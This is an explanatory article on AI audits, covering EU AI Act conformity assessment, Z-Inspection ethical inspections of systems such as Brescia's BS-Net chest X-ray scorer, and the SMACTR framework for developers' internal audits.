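# AI audits inside and outside the developer: ethical inspections by independent teams and EU conformity assessment

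## What AI audits, ethical inspections and conformity assessments are

An AI audit is a review in which someone gathers evidence and judges whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard, a company's own policy or a set of ethical principles. An ethical inspection is a related review, voluntary and non-binding, in which a team from several disciplines looks for ethical, technical, legal and social problems in one AI system, in the setting where people use it. A conformity assessment is a legal procedure. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, it shows whether a "high-risk" system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it.

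Researchers do not quite agree on how broadly to define "audit". *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) describes a structured process in which an auditor checks past or present behaviour for consistency with predefined standards, regulations or norms. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that the evaluation must be independent. Taken strictly, that would rule out a developer's review of its own system, but the same chapter also describes "internal audits" by an organisation's own team. It seems more useful to treat independence as a matter of degree.

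Some of the confusion comes from the history of the word "audit". Mökander dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditors in workplaces, food production and aviation check what a business does against its own policies and the law. Social scientists use "audit" to mean a field experiment. In one, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under different names, and the white-sounding names brought 50% more callbacks than the black-sounding ones. Buolamwini and Gebru did something comparable with AI in 2018, when they showed that systems for classifying faces by gender were much more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women.

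An experiment of that kind tests a system's outputs, and outsiders can often run it without the developer's help. An audit modelled on financial auditing examines how an organisation works, and it depends on the organisation giving auditors access to its files. Both are called AI auditing, so a reader learns very little from being told that a company has had its system audited without also knowing who did the audit, against which criteria, and on what evidence.

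Conformity assessment fits the general definition well because a statute sets its criteria. Ethical inspection fits it more loosely. In Z-Inspection, which academic researchers developed for such inspections, experts also examine evidence for the claims made about a system, but they describe the problems in their own words before matching them to a published list of requirements. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) presents the process as a complement to legal compliance checks.

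### Who reviews, and whether the law requires it

A company can review its own AI system or have an outside organisation do it, and under EU law either kind of review can be voluntary or compulsory. When an outside review is compulsory, it is done by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments as a third party.

| | Voluntary | Required by law |
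|---|---|---|
| **Internal reviewer** | A developer works through ALTAI, a self-assessment list from an EU expert group | The maker of a recruitment system assesses it alone, under the AI Act's "internal control" procedure |
| **External reviewer** | A team of outside experts inspects a hospital's system with Z-Inspection | A notified body examines a medical device that contains diagnostic AI |

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, only biometric systems currently call for notified bodies among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Systems for the other listed uses must undergo an internal review, unless they also fall under product law that brings in a third party. Even specialists get this wrong. Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies as the evaluators of high-risk systems in hiring, education and policing.

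The distinction between internal and external audits is not perfectly clear. Vetter and colleagues call their inspections independent, and the experts take no money from the organisation whose system they examine. But they also write that they conducted all their assessments "as self-assessments together with the stakeholders owning the use-cases", so the outside reviewers worked with the owner.

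### The 2019 ethics guidelines

ALTAI, Z-Inspection and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems all draw on the guidelines for trustworthy AI that the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a European Commission advisory group, presented in April 2019. The first draft received more than 500 comments, according to the Commission's page on the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group held that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical, and technically and socially robust.

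Under that heading, the group set four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a result). It is hard to check a system against principles this general, so the group derived seven requirements from them. The table pairs each requirement with the nearest rule for high-risk systems in the AI Act, though the matches are approximate.

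| Requirement in the guidelines | What it covers | Nearest rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Informed decisions by people, and means of overseeing the system | Human oversight (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reliability, a fallback plan | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, data quality, legitimate access to data | Data governance (Article 10), alongside separate data protection law |
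| Transparency | Traceability, explanation, notice that one is dealing with AI | Logs (Article 12); information for users (Article 13) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, involving those affected | Detection and correction of bias in data (Article 10) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, effects on society and future generations | No article of its own |
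| Accountability | Responsibility for outcomes, auditability, redress | Technical documentation (Article 11); quality management (Article 17) |

ALTAI grew directly out of the guidelines, whose third chapter contained an assessment list with a set of questions for each requirement. From June to December 2019, the Commission invited organisations to try the list and report back through a survey, interviews and an online forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* announcement. The group then revised the list and presented the final version in July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool.

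AI HLEG's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) is "intended for self-evaluation purposes", so it does not validate claims. The people who built or run the system answer the questions, and no outsider checks their evidence. A developer who ran a careful bias test can therefore give the same answer as one who only believes the system is fair. A completed list can still be useful as a record of what an organisation thinks of its own system, but it cannot show whether the organisation is right.

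Vetter and colleagues found other limits when they used the list on real systems. Many of the robustness questions concern cyber attacks, but the devices they assessed had no internet connection. The questions on universal design made little sense for tools that only a small group of specialists would use. Some recommendations were too general to act on, such as the advice that a system should suit the variety of preferences and abilities in society. They still found the list a good starting point for deciding what to assess more closely.

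The link between the guidelines and the AI Act is less direct, but lawmakers recorded it in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. According to *Recital 7*, in the European Commission's text, the rules for high-risk systems take the guidelines into account. *Recital 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the seven requirements by name but calls them non-binding ethical "principles", a word the expert group reserved for a separate set of four. The recital treats them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct, alongside the binding rules.

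So the Act adopted much of the content but left some of it optional, mostly including environmental and social effects. It also left optional the question of whether AI is the right solution to the problem, which Vetter and colleagues regard as central for every AI system. A system can meet every legal requirement and still be a poor idea, which is a main reason to have ethical inspections alongside conformity assessment.

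### The product-safety model

The AI Act enforces its requirements through a model that the EU already used for goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Lawmakers write the requirements in general terms, and European standards organisations work out the technical detail. Once the EU has cited such a "harmonised standard" in its Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Before sale, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, alone or with a third party depending on the product, and then attaches the CE marking. Public authorities check products already on the market and can order a manufacturer to correct or withdraw them.

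People often take the CE marking for an official seal of approval. It is not one. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, it is a marking by which the provider itself indicates conformity. The same article fixes the main roles:

- The **provider** develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.
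- The **deployer** uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.
- The **notified body** tests, inspects and certifies as a third party, where the law calls for one. A national "notifying authority" designates it and monitors it.
- The **market surveillance authority** is the national authority that checks systems after they have reached the market.

A software firm that sells a program for ranking job applications is the provider, and the employer who buys it is the deployer. A hospital that develops a triage tool for its own wards is both, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. For some systems built on general-purpose AI models (models, such as large language models, that can serve many different tasks), the supervising authority is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, rather than a national authority.

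### Which systems are high-risk

Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment under the Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 6* provides two ways into the category.

One route to high-risk status is through existing product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require third-party assessment of the product. In July 2026 EU lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component, reasoning that the old one could include systems that posed little danger. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Presumably, a program that shortens waiting times for a lift would not count, but one that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger would. The same amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's direct reach,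 and the Commission is to write matching AI requirements into the machinery regulation instead.

The other way in depends on what the system is for. artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Annex III* lists eight areas:

1. biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition
2. critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity
3. education and vocational training, including admissions and the monitoring of exams
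4. employment, from job advertisements to dismissal
5. essential services, including public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

Not every system in these areas is high-risk. A provider can claim an exception if the system poses no significant risk of harm and does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or polishing something a person has already finished. A system that profiles people, by automatically processing personal data to evaluate them, never qualifies. The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies, but it has to register the system in an EU database and document its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see.

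Much therefore depends on how providers interpret Article 6. The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples. Its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* was open for comment until 23 July.

### When the rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it applies in stages, and the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most of them were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the European Union published the amending regulation with a new timetable. The requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of their providers and deployers will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, sixteen months later than planned. For systems that are high-risk because of product law, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year late.

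The lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that had been slow to set up their national authorities and the framework for conformity assessment. Without the standards, providers would have had to meet general legal requirements without the detail that normally shows them how. The lawmakers argued that keeping the old date would have raised the cost of compliance without good reason. The new dates are fixed and will not change automatically if the standards are late again, so the lawmakers could only urge the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time.

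Systems already in use also get a grace period. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without a conformity assessment under the Act as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment program that first goes on sale in November 2027 could in principle stay outside the new rules for years. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

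## How an independent team carries out an ethical inspection

The organisation responsible for an AI system, known in Z-Inspection as the use-case owner, can ask for an ethical inspection at any stage, from first design to retirement. Z-Inspection began as a university project in which computer scientists tried to apply the 2019 ethics guidelines to a real system. Vetter and colleagues recount that the researchers could judge the technology, but did not know enough about its field of use, or about ethics, to see how its flaws would affect people. They brought in experts who did, and then needed a procedure for combining everyone's findings.

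The procedure has three phases. During set-up, the team and the owner agree on the terms of the inspection and choose the experts. In the assess phase, the team collects evidence, looks for problems and sorts them under the seven requirements of the guidelines. In the resolve phase, it works out what to recommend. Someone keeps a log throughout.

*Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19* (Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues, 2022) describes one inspection in detail. The inspected system came from Brescia in northern Italy, where COVID-19 patients overwhelmed the public hospital in March 2020. Radiologists there began to grade lung damage on chest X-rays with the Brixia score, which is the sum of ratings from 0 to 3 for each of six lung zones. Engineers and radiologists then trained a set of neural networks, called BS-Net, to estimate the score. The hospital put BS-Net into experimental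 use in December 2020. For each X-ray, it shows the radiologist an estimated score, confidence values, and a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the result.

### Setting up the inspection

Before anyone examines the system, the team and the owner establish who asked for the inspection, what will happen to the results, whether the inspection leaves out any important group of people, and whether a team, perhaps a different one, will come back to the system later. They also check that the inspection is lawful and agree on how to treat the owner's intellectual property. Experts may have to sign non-disclosure agreements and leave some details out of their publications. Intellectual property was easy to handle in the Brescia inspection because the developers had released the dataset, the model's architecture and its trained weights under an open-source licence.

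The team then looks for conflicts of interest. If an outside vendor built all or part of the system, nobody from the vendor may join the team, and the owner must declare that it has no dealings with the vendor that could cause a conflict. In some cases the owner also relayed all messages between the vendor and the team, so the two never spoke. Vetter and colleagues adopted these rules mainly because of one inspection of a product already on sale, where they felt the original developers had too much at stake to take part. The owner's staff do sit on the team, which is a separate problem for its independence.

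The choice of experts probably affects the outcome more than anything else in this phase. Vetter and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people and offer a model team of 15:

| Role | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Team lead | 1 | Coordinates the work and the writing of reports |
| Rapporteur | 1 | Takes minutes, runs the meetings with the owner, organises documents |
| Use-case owners | 2 | Explain the system and supply evidence |
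| Domain experts | 3 | Check that the system addresses a well-stated problem in their field |
| Technical experts | 3 | Assess the model, the data and the tests |
| Representative of end users | 1 | Gives the view of the people who will work with the system |
| Ethicists | 2 | Help the others recognise ethical problems and find ways to deal with them |
| Legal experts | 2 | Warn early of liability, privacy and discrimination problems |

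It is useful to include several experts from the same field because they want different things from a system. A general physician may judge a tool for skin lesions differently from a dermatologist, and doctors who treat different populations notice different gaps. But a large team is slow, and people who join late can upset the balance of views. The Brescia inspection team was far larger than recommended. Allahabadi and colleagues counted more than 50 experts, while Vetter and colleagues counted more than 40.

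The model team does not include people affected by the system, such as patients, although Vetter and colleagues list them among the required roles and give them a working group. They write that more experiments are needed to learn whether and how to involve such people. Patient representatives took part in the Brescia inspection, but Allahabadi and colleagues still concluded that the patient perspective was missing, especially that of people treated while the hospital was using the system.

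Finally, the team sets the boundaries of the inspection. It always considers a system together with the people and institutions around it, so it has to decide how much of that context to include. For Brescia, the team included the pandemic and asked whether a hospital in an emergency may accept lower standards than in normal times. It also asked what to compare the system with. Allahabadi and colleagues argue that a rested specialist would be the wrong standard if the real alternative is an exhausted one.

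### Scenarios and claims

The assess phase begins with workshops in which the owner presents the system and the experts ask questions. Together they write socio-technical scenarios, which describe the system in use, including its aim, the people involved and what they expect, the work process, the technology and the wider setting.

The Brescia team wrote three scenarios. One matched current practice, with radiologists at the hospital using the score as a second opinion. The other two were possible future uses: a website where anyone could upload an X-ray and receive a score, perhaps in places with few radiologists, and the automatic scoring of large archives for research. The scenario affects, among other things, how much the limits of the training data matter. BS-Net had learned from X-rays taken at one hospital in one month. This is a limitation even in Brescia, but it is much more serious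 if a clinic on another continent, with other equipment and other lung diseases, relies on the website.

The workshops also showed that radiologists could at first see the system's score only after saving their own report. They asked to see it earlier because that suited their workflow, and the hospital agreed. Several groups of experts later objected to this change.

The team needs the owner's information but can't accept it without checking it. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control the account of how a system would be used and whom it would affect, even when they had no experience of its wider effects. The team therefore asks for verifiable claims, which are precise statements that the owner can support with evidence. It organises them using the Claims, Arguments, and Evidence (CAE) method, breaking a broad claim into narrower ones that are easier to check and explaining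 why the evidence supports each of them.

The claim that BS-Net helps tired radiologists contains at least two narrower claims: that the system's scores are close to those of good radiologists, and that radiologists make fewer mistakes when they see the scores. The developers had some evidence for the first, since five radiologists had agreed on scores for 150 of the test images. They would have needed a clinical trial to support the second, and had not completed one. A team that accepted the broad claim could easily have missed this difference in evidence.

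The team also clarifies vague words, as well as technical terms that mean different things in different disciplines. If an owner says that a system is fair, for example, the team asks for a definition of fairness.

### Working groups and ethical tensions

After the workshops, the experts divide into groups by background. Each group studies the scenarios separately and writes a preliminary report in its own words. This lets the groups work in parallel and, the organisers hope, keeps them from influencing one another too early. The groups then comment on each other's drafts before finishing their reports.

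The Brescia team formed eight groups. The technical group had 21 members, the general medical group had 15, and the radiology group had only three, all independent radiologists. Four other groups covered ethics, healthcare ethics, law, and social science and policy, and two coordinators made up the eighth.

Their reports show why the inspection needed more than one kind of doctor. The radiologists liked the interface and thought the system would fit easily into their work. They said reading such an X-ray takes two or three minutes, so their colleagues would not use a tool that added much time. The other doctors worried more about what happens after the radiologist finishes. A collapsed lung can need urgent treatment but does not raise the Brixia score, so a low score might falsely reassure a busy clinician.

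Many of these experts have no training in ethics, so the team gives them a catalogue of common conflicts between values, which Whittlestone and colleagues published in 2019:

- accuracy and fairness
- accuracy and explainability
- privacy and transparency
- quality of services and privacy
- personalisation and solidarity
- convenience and dignity
- efficiency and safety or sustainability
- satisfaction of preferences and equality

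The experts can also check who gains and who loses, whether short-term gains lead to long-term harm, and whether local benefits harm a wider population. This is meant to help someone who has found a technical or medical problem explain why it is also an ethical one.

In Brescia, one conflict concerned patients' data. The developers wanted data quickly, but informed consent was hard to get from people in hospital with COVID-19. The ethics committee and the regional government relaxed the data protection requirements, and the experts could not establish whether this waiver had ended. They also could not tell whether the developers had fully anonymised the data or had only replaced the names with codes, in which case European data protection law could still require consent.

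### Mapping the issues and merging the lists

Each group now has a list of problems in free text. The groups then match every problem to the principles and requirements in the 2019 guidelines, a step Vetter and colleagues call mapping. This gives the experts a shared vocabulary, which they need because a radiologist, a lawyer and a programmer may describe the same problem in different terms. The four principles turned out to be too broad and the many sub-requirements too detailed, so the groups mostly work with the seven requirements.

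The healthcare ethics group in Brescia needed three meetings. At the first, its members listed the issues in key words and divided them up, and each then described a few in writing. At the second, they mapped only a couple of issues to the requirements, because they had to discuss what the requirements meant, and this discussion changed how they understood the issues. They mapped the rest individually and compared the results at the third meeting.

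One issue from this inspection was low transparency. As Vetter and colleagues describe it, the X-ray can be hard to connect with the resulting score because the system has many complex parts. The experts placed the issue under three requirements, each tied to a different principle: transparency (explicability), human agency and oversight (respect for human autonomy), and technical robustness and safety (prevention of harm).

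Transparency is the obvious one. The other two presumably arise because a radiologist who can't follow how the system reached a score will find it harder to overrule the system with confidence or notice its mistakes.

The team then has to merge the groups' lists. People can do this by hand when there are fewer than about ten issues, but the Brescia groups had produced more than 50. Seven "mappers" from the different groups first sorted the issues by requirement, expecting to find duplicates next to each other. This did not work well, because the groups had often put similar issues under different requirements, and their different jargon made the duplicates even harder to spot.

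So the team built a language-processing tool that clustered descriptions with similar meanings. The clusters were imperfect, but they made the list much easier to manage. The mappers then discussed the list and agreed on a final version. Vetter and colleagues had used the tool in only this one inspection, and they regard the human discussion as essential.

Allahabadi and colleagues published the five issues that the team considered most important:

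| Issue | Groups that raised it | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has proved a clinical benefit | Healthcare; healthcare ethics | Technical robustness and safety |
| The protection of patients' data is uncertain | Social science; healthcare ethics; ethics; technical; legal | Privacy and data governance; transparency |
| The system lacks transparency | Radiologists; healthcare; technical | Technical robustness and safety; transparency |
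| The score might bias radiologists | Radiologists; technical; ethics; social science; legal | Human agency and oversight; accountability |
| The training data are too few and not representative | Healthcare; technical; ethics | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; technical robustness and safety |

The final list describes the transparency issue somewhat differently. It no longer mentions the system's many parts. It now says that the score captures a single moment, varies with image quality, and measures lung damage in general rather than COVID-19, and that patients may not know an AI system contributed to their diagnosis. The issue is also no longer mapped to human agency and oversight. The new description is arguably more useful to a hospital, but a developer who read only the final list would not learn that the experts had found the system's design hard to follow.

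### Recommendations and monitoring

The team's response to a conflict between values depends on the kind of conflict. Vetter and colleagues use three categories, again taken from Whittlestone and colleagues, and the experts decide by consensus which one applies.

In a **true dilemma**, two values are incompatible, so any choice sacrifices something. The team advises the owner to acknowledge the conflict and explain openly which trade-off they have chosen and why.

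A **dilemma in practice** exists because of current limits, such as too little data or time. These limits are often technical, and so is the advice, which may be to collect more data, validate the model further, or give users a better way to report problems to the developers.

With a **false dilemma**, there is another option that satisfies both values, and the team recommends it.

The issue of low transparency shows how much the category of an ethical conflict can depend on facts. The technical group in Brescia suggested that conventional image-processing methods might replace the neural networks that find and align the lungs in each X-ray. These methods follow fixed rules, so it would be easier to trace how an image led to a score. If they work as well as the neural networks, the conflict between accuracy and explainability is a false dilemma, at least for this part of the system. If they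 are less accurate, the developers have to look for a better alternative or choose between the two values.

But this suggestion is not among the ten recommendations that Allahabadi and colleagues published. The closest is that the developers should provide a service through which outsiders can test the model on their own data, which would show how the system behaves without making its workings simpler. The ten are only a selection, so the owner may have heard the suggestion in some other form. Still, a reader can't trace this issue from its description to a remedy, which is a weakness in a process that relies so heavily on written records.

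The team also recommended that radiologists look at the score only after writing their own report, so that it would not bias them. The system had worked this way until radiologists asked for the change. Because the training data was narrow, the team called for a large set of images from several institutions and regions. It advised hospitals to prepare policies on consent and patients' rights before collecting data, so that they would not have to improvise them in an emergency.

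To assess clinical benefit, the team proposed a trial comparing BS-Net alone, a radiologist alone, and the two together. The paper gives inconsistent criteria for success. In its description of the issue, the radiologist and BS-Net together should outperform BS-Net alone, but in its recommendation they should outperform the radiologist alone. The test in the recommendation is better because the hospital already has radiologists and wants to know whether BS-Net improves their work.

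An inspection covers a system at one stage of its life, and a good result can go out of date. Developers retrain models, hospitals replace equipment, and users start to rely on a tool in ways nobody planned. The resolve phase can therefore include later monitoring, which Vetter and colleagues call "ethical maintenance". The Brescia team left monitoring for a second stage. The developers already tracked every prediction and had set up alarms for unusual scores. These alarms are useful because manufacturers often make updates to X-ray machines' software that the hospital has no control over, but they would not show whether radiologists had stopped using their own judgment.

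The owner receives a report and recommendations but no certificate, and may ignore the advice. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) suggests that an inspection may still prepare an organisation for the administrative work that the AI Act requires. This is plausible, because an owner who has gathered evidence about data, tests and risks could reuse some of it in the technical documentation. However, the procedure does not aim at compliance, and Allahabadi and colleagues left legal issues out of their published assessment.

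### What three other inspections added

Z-Inspection teams also assessed a deployed system that detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls, and they extended the method in inspections of three other systems. One was a tool to help dermatologists understand an AI system's predictions about whether a skin lesion is malignant. It was still being designed, so the experts worked with the developers as co-designers.

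In that project, two expert opinions conflicted, though both were reasonable. Discussing them openly led the developers to reconsider and refine the tool's main goal, an effect that a reviewer who arrives after deployment can rarely have. Vetter and colleagues found that opposing views of what a system can do may each have support in peer-reviewed research, and they advise teams to record both.

*Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024) describes a case outside medicine, in the Dutch province of Fryslân (Friesland). The province has to monitor biodiversity in its nature reserves, but ecologists survey the heathland by hand only about once a decade. A contractor built a system that uses satellite images to detect unwanted grasses, which spread over heather when there is too much nitrogen. From May 2022 to January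 2023, a Z-Inspection team assessed the system with the province and a government IT unit. The team had three groups, one for technology, one for ecology, and one for ethics and fundamental rights.

Evidence from one group sometimes settled a question for another. The technical experts established that each pixel covered at least ten metres of ground, so nobody could identify a person in the images. This allowed the ethics group to drop that privacy concern. The technical experts also found a problem with the accuracy figures. The developers counted the system as agreeing with an ecologist if both put the grass cover below 50%, or both above it. By that measure, the system did well on land that was clearly healthy or clearly degraded, but the measure showed little about how it did on the areas in between.

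This pilot was new in its combination with the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which Utrecht University developed for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 15 government projects that used the tool. FRAIA's section on fundamental rights has seven steps, in which an organisation identifies the rights and laws that an algorithm affects, judges how serious any infringement is, and considers whether the algorithm's purpose justifies it.

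The pilot team used only two of the steps, identifying the rights and judging the seriousness, because the rest overlapped with Z-Inspection. It found FRAIA's four-level scale of seriousness too complicated and discussed ways to reduce the risks instead. FRAIA concentrates on rights that an algorithm may infringe, but the team also considered one that this system was supposed to promote, the right to a healthy environment. It treated that benefit as a claim that needed evidence.

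The ethical discussion went further than the rights assessment. The experts asked whether it would be fair to demand changes from farmers when part of the nitrogen came from elsewhere, and whether politicians might use the system's results to support unpopular decisions that they wanted to make anyway. They also asked whether ecologists would lose their skills. They advised the province not to use the system, with its current limitations, for decisions about individuals, such as business permits. Boonstra and colleagues warn that it was tempting to evaluate the government's nitrogen policy as well, so someone has to keep the team within its scope. They consider the method most suitable for high-risk algorithms because it takes so much time and knowledge.

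In the most recent case, researchers at Seoul National University in South Korea had built a tool called XPRS to explain polygenic risk scores, which combine the small effects of many genetic variants into one estimate of a person's risk of a disease, here type 2 diabetes. Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, report how three groups of experts reviewed the early design. The medical group's main complaint was that the developers had not made clear which doctor would use the tool, at what point in a patient's care, and for what decision. It also pointed out that a genetic explanation can be correct and still be useless in a short consultation. The technical group judged that the tool was not yet ready for clinical use.

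This project tried out HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The team was short of time and expertise, so it had an AI system draft sample answers to some of the HUDERIA questions. The drafts raised some points the experts had not thought of and gave them a structure for their analysis. But some of the answers were too general and others did not fit the case well, so the experts had to check and rework them. Beuthan and colleagues do not regard the drafts as an assessment in their own right.

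### Would another team reach the same conclusions?

One objection to ethical inspections is that the result depends on who carries them out. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the exact mapping of an issue "strongly depends on the background of the person performing the mapping". They see this as an advantage, because experts from different fields show different sides of a problem. But they also admit that a team may wrongly dismiss information because of its biases or gaps in its knowledge.

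The reply is fairly convincing about the mapping. In the Korean project, the ethics group asked whether doctors and patients would understand the tool's explanations. The two mappings that Beuthan and colleagues print for this question are to accountability and technical robustness, not transparency. Another team would very likely have chosen differently, but the developers would have learned the same thing. The labels do matter when counting a system's problems under each requirement or comparing it with another system, and such figures would mean very little.

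It matters whether another team would find the same problems. In the Brescia inspection, five groups with different backgrounds all noticed that the score might bias radiologists, which is somewhat encouraging. But these groups had met the same developers and commented on each other's drafts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Only the healthcare and healthcare ethics groups pointed out that there was no proof of a clinical benefit. A smaller team without those specialists might have missed one of the most serious gaps in the evidence. Vetter and colleagues also mention that earlier teams had no experts on human behaviour or interface design, so those teams may have missed other problems.

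A consensus can also hide disagreement. The general medical group in Brescia thought BS-Net avoided some of the "black box" worries that other AI tools raise, while the technical group wanted simpler components to make it more transparent. On this point, the final list contains only the claim that the system lacks transparency. It would have served the hospital better to write down both views, which was Vetter and colleagues' own advice from the skin-lesion project.

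The guidelines introduce another bias, as Allahabadi and colleagues acknowledge, because a team that has to map everything to a fixed list may neglect what is not on it. The Korean ethics group, for example, wanted to include the wider debate about the social effects of genetic testing, but left it unmapped because it went beyond the guidelines. Z-Inspection allows a team to use another framework, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, but that framework would presumably have gaps of its own.

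Vetter and colleagues report no experiment in which two teams separately inspected the same system. They kept a change to the method only if it proved useful in at least one further inspection, but they judged the usefulness themselves. A proper test would give two teams the same documents and the same access to the developers. It should compare their lists of issues before the mapping, because differences in labels would confuse the comparison afterwards, and then compare their recommendations. If both teams found the main problems and differed only on minor ones, the objection would be much weaker.

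Until then, it seems reasonable to treat an inspection as something like scientific peer review, as Vetter and colleagues suggest. Two reviewers of a paper often raise different points, and the author can benefit from both. An inspection can likewise show the system's owner problems that the owner had overlooked, and each can be checked on its merits. It is much weaker evidence that the system has no other problems, because a different team might have found some.

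## How developers audit their own systems

The Brescia inspectors could examine BS-Net closely because its developers had published the data and the trained model. Many companies treat both as trade secrets. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that an outside auditor can then test only a system's outputs. Outside audits also tend to come after launch, when the system may already have harmed people.

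An auditor who works for the developer can look at the training data and earlier versions of the model. They can also ask an engineer why the team chose one dataset over another, while that choice is still easy to change. Auditors can help stop a launch too, though usually only indirectly. In the procedure that Raji and colleagues propose, auditors report to managers, who may then delay or abandon the product. The auditors' influence therefore depends on whether the managers are willing to lose money because of an audit.

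### The 2020 framework

The step-by-step method for auditing AI products internally largely goes back to "Closing the AI Accountability Gap", a 2020 paper by nine authors, eight of whom worked at Google. They borrowed techniques from aerospace and medical devices, where manufacturers have long had to document how they design a product and what could go wrong with it. Because there was no accepted external standard for ethical AI, the paper proposed that auditors measure a product against the company's own published AI principles.

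The framework's name, SMACTR, comes from its five stages:

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarify what the product is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, and begin a list of possible failures | Stakeholder map; report on interviews with staff |
| Artifact collection | Check that the product team has documented its work | Checklist; model cards; datasheets |
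| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend what to do | Final risk analysis; plan for reducing risks; design history file; summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a child abuse screening tool. The other runs photo booths and wants software that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

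During scoping, the auditors read the product team's requirements and do little with the system itself. They also ask who might be affected, with help from a review board that should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups. They expect the photo booth to annoy or exclude customers at worst, while a mistake by the screening tool could separate a family or lead to a child's death.

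In the mapping stage, the auditors interview the people who made the technical decisions. Decisions that were sensible on their own may still combine badly. The interviews can also show where a technical setting involves a choice between values that isn't obvious. If engineers tune the screening tool to produce fewer false alarms, it will probably miss more children in danger, and a company should not leave that choice to whoever sets the threshold. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard technique in safety engineering, in which they list the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each.

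The auditors then collect the documentation. A model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people, and a datasheet describes what a dataset contains and how it was collected. The smile detector's training data came from CelebA, a public set of face images in which about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. If a document is missing, the auditors may tell the product team to write it, or write it themselves. Writing it themselves seems risky, since they would later rely on their own account of someone else's work.

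Most of the testing happens at this stage, and the auditors use the list of possible failures to decide what to test first. They might test the smile detector with images designed to confuse it, and give the screening tool a range of profiles to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. They then rate each risk by combining its likelihood, estimated from the tests, with its severity, assessed in the earlier stages.

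In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers agree on a plan. The photo booth can go ahead if the engineers retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The screening tool may be delayed or cancelled. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct the important decisions.

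Because both clients are invented, the examples cannot show whether auditors would persuade a company to turn down a paying customer. The framework also leaves open some of the hardest decisions, including how to choose which systems to audit and what level of performance is acceptable. For example, it sets no limit on how much worse the smile detector may work for older people. Without such limits, a company with vague principles can easily pass its own audit. Raji and colleagues suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering.

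### The internal audit function

SMACTR is a procedure for auditing one product, whereas in corporate governance "internal audit" usually means a permanent team that checks whether the whole company manages its risks properly. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the companies building the most capable general-purpose models should each have such a team.

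The "three lines model" is the usual way to describe the position of internal audit. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, who are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists in areas such as compliance and security, who help the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in building products or managing their risks and reports to the board of directors rather than to senior management.

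The reporting line matters because most board members work part-time and depend on executives for information, and an executive may tell them what they want to hear. Under this model, the chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust those reports.

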